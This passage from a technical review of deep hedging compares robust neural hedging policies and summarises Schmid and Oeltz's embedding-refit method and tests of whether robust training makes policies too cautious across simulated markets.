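Using both changes cuts the far-future tail loss by 19%, while the mean profit falls by only 0.04. In theory, the means should be this close, because without trading costs they can differ only because of the drift. A tester who compared only the means would miss the improvement and slightly prefer the ordinary policy. The extra weight on recent data reduces the tail loss by another 0.05, well within the variation between training runs.

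The rise from 6.87 to 8.99 may not be due entirely to transfer, because the later block may be harder to hedge. Separating the two effects would require a policy trained on that block. The robust policies also deteriorated, with the best one's figure rising from 5.95 to 7.22, an increase of 21% compared with 31% for the ordinary policy. The comparison doesn't include a formula hedge that uses the current variance, so the policies' distance from the variance-optimal hedge is unknown.

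### Refitting a few numbers instead of the whole network

Schmid and Oeltz (2025), in *Towards a fast and robust deep hedging approach*, adapt a policy after the market changes, whereas the remedies so far prepare it in advance. They train one network on many markets and give each market its own short list of numbers, called an embedding, as an extra input. Training adjusts the network's weights and all the embeddings together. For a new market, they freeze the weights and fit only a new embedding, starting from the average of the existing ones. This takes much less data than fitting a network and reduces the risk of overfitting.

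In the first experiment, the markets were Black-Scholes models with volatilities from 10% to 80%, and the embedding was a single number. After training, that number was an almost linear function of volatility, so it in effect gave the network the volatility input it had been missing. But the embedding is constant along a path, so it can't follow volatility that changes from day to day.

The experiments compared the standard deviation of the final profit for a 30-day call with that of the Black-Scholes hedge, which is close to variance-optimal in these markets. With more than 2,000 training paths per market, the policy nearly matched this benchmark. With 100 paths per market, its standard deviation was 1.4 times as large as with 6,400. Refitting the embedding for one market did as well as training a separate network when there were 1,000 paths, and better when there were fewer. This difference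 matters for real data, because collecting ten separate 30-day paths takes ten months and collecting 1,000 takes 82 years.

The second experiment used Heston models, Heston models with jumps, and a third stochastic-volatility model with jumps. Schmid and Oeltz fitted each model to options on 50 underlying assets, giving 150 markets, and used an embedding of eight numbers. The benchmark was a Black-Scholes delta computed with each market's average realized volatility, not a variance-optimal hedge.

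| Variance of profit across markets | Black-Scholes delta | Embedding policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.000387 | 0.000294 |
| Median | 0.0000346 | 0.0000361 |
| Largest | 0.0392 | 0.0252 |

The mean variance falls by 24%, but the median rises by 4%. The largest variance falls by 0.0140, which lowers the mean over the 150 markets by 0.000093, its entire improvement. If the same market was the worst for both hedges, that market accounts for the reported gain, and the policy did about as well as Black-Scholes in the others taken together. All the data are simulated and trading is free, so the method's value on market prices remains untested.

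### Can a robust policy be too cautious?

Mueller and colleagues illustrate the danger of preparing for the worst case with an investor who knows only that an asset's average return lies in a range that includes zero. An investor who prepares for the worst value in that range never buys, however likely a positive return is. They also consider minimizing the worst regret, the shortfall against someone who knows the true return. The resulting policy specializes in its estimate of the return and adapts too slowly when the return changes.

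When the stock has no drift and trading is free, excess caution gives up no expected profit and can only widen the spread. For example, hedging the 30-day call for 25% volatility in a 20% market raises the standard deviation from 0.36 to 0.41. The training objective also makes policies cautious, because large errors dominate a tail measure or a squared error and occur mostly in turbulent markets. Any policy trained on a mixture of markets therefore tends to fit the turbulent ones at the expense of the calm ones.

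In Mueller and colleagues' experiments, occasional redraws of volatility raised the loss in the calm market that most favored a single draw. The increase was 9% for the straddle and 43% for the option on two stocks, though the latter started from a very low level. When they redrew volatility more and more often, the policy eventually did worse both in steady markets and after a change, which supports their criticism of daily redrawing. As He and colleagues acknowledge, their results are sensitive to the choice of δ. A ball that is too large can cause the same problem.

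Schneider and colleagues tested for excess caution directly. For each of the five stocks in He and colleagues' test, they hedged an option on the stock's average price. They trained on models fitted to prices from 2008 to 2019, chose settings on 2020 to 2023, and tested on models fitted to 2024 and 2025, when the worst falls were milder. They tested each stock with both fixed and random parameters, which gave ten comparisons. Their combined method had a lower entropic risk than ordinary training in six, the same in three and a higher one in one. Extra caution usually did no harm in a calmer market, at least when a validation set determined how much to use. However, the test paths came from fitted models, and entropic risk again emphasized losses.

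Whether training with occasional redraws is worthwhile depends on how often markets change. In the volatility experiment, redraws improved the score by 1.48% of the stock price in the most favorable case and worsened it by 0.51% in the least favorable. If only those two cases could occur and the seller cared about the probability-weighted average score, redraws would be worthwhile whenever the favorable case had a probability above about one in four.
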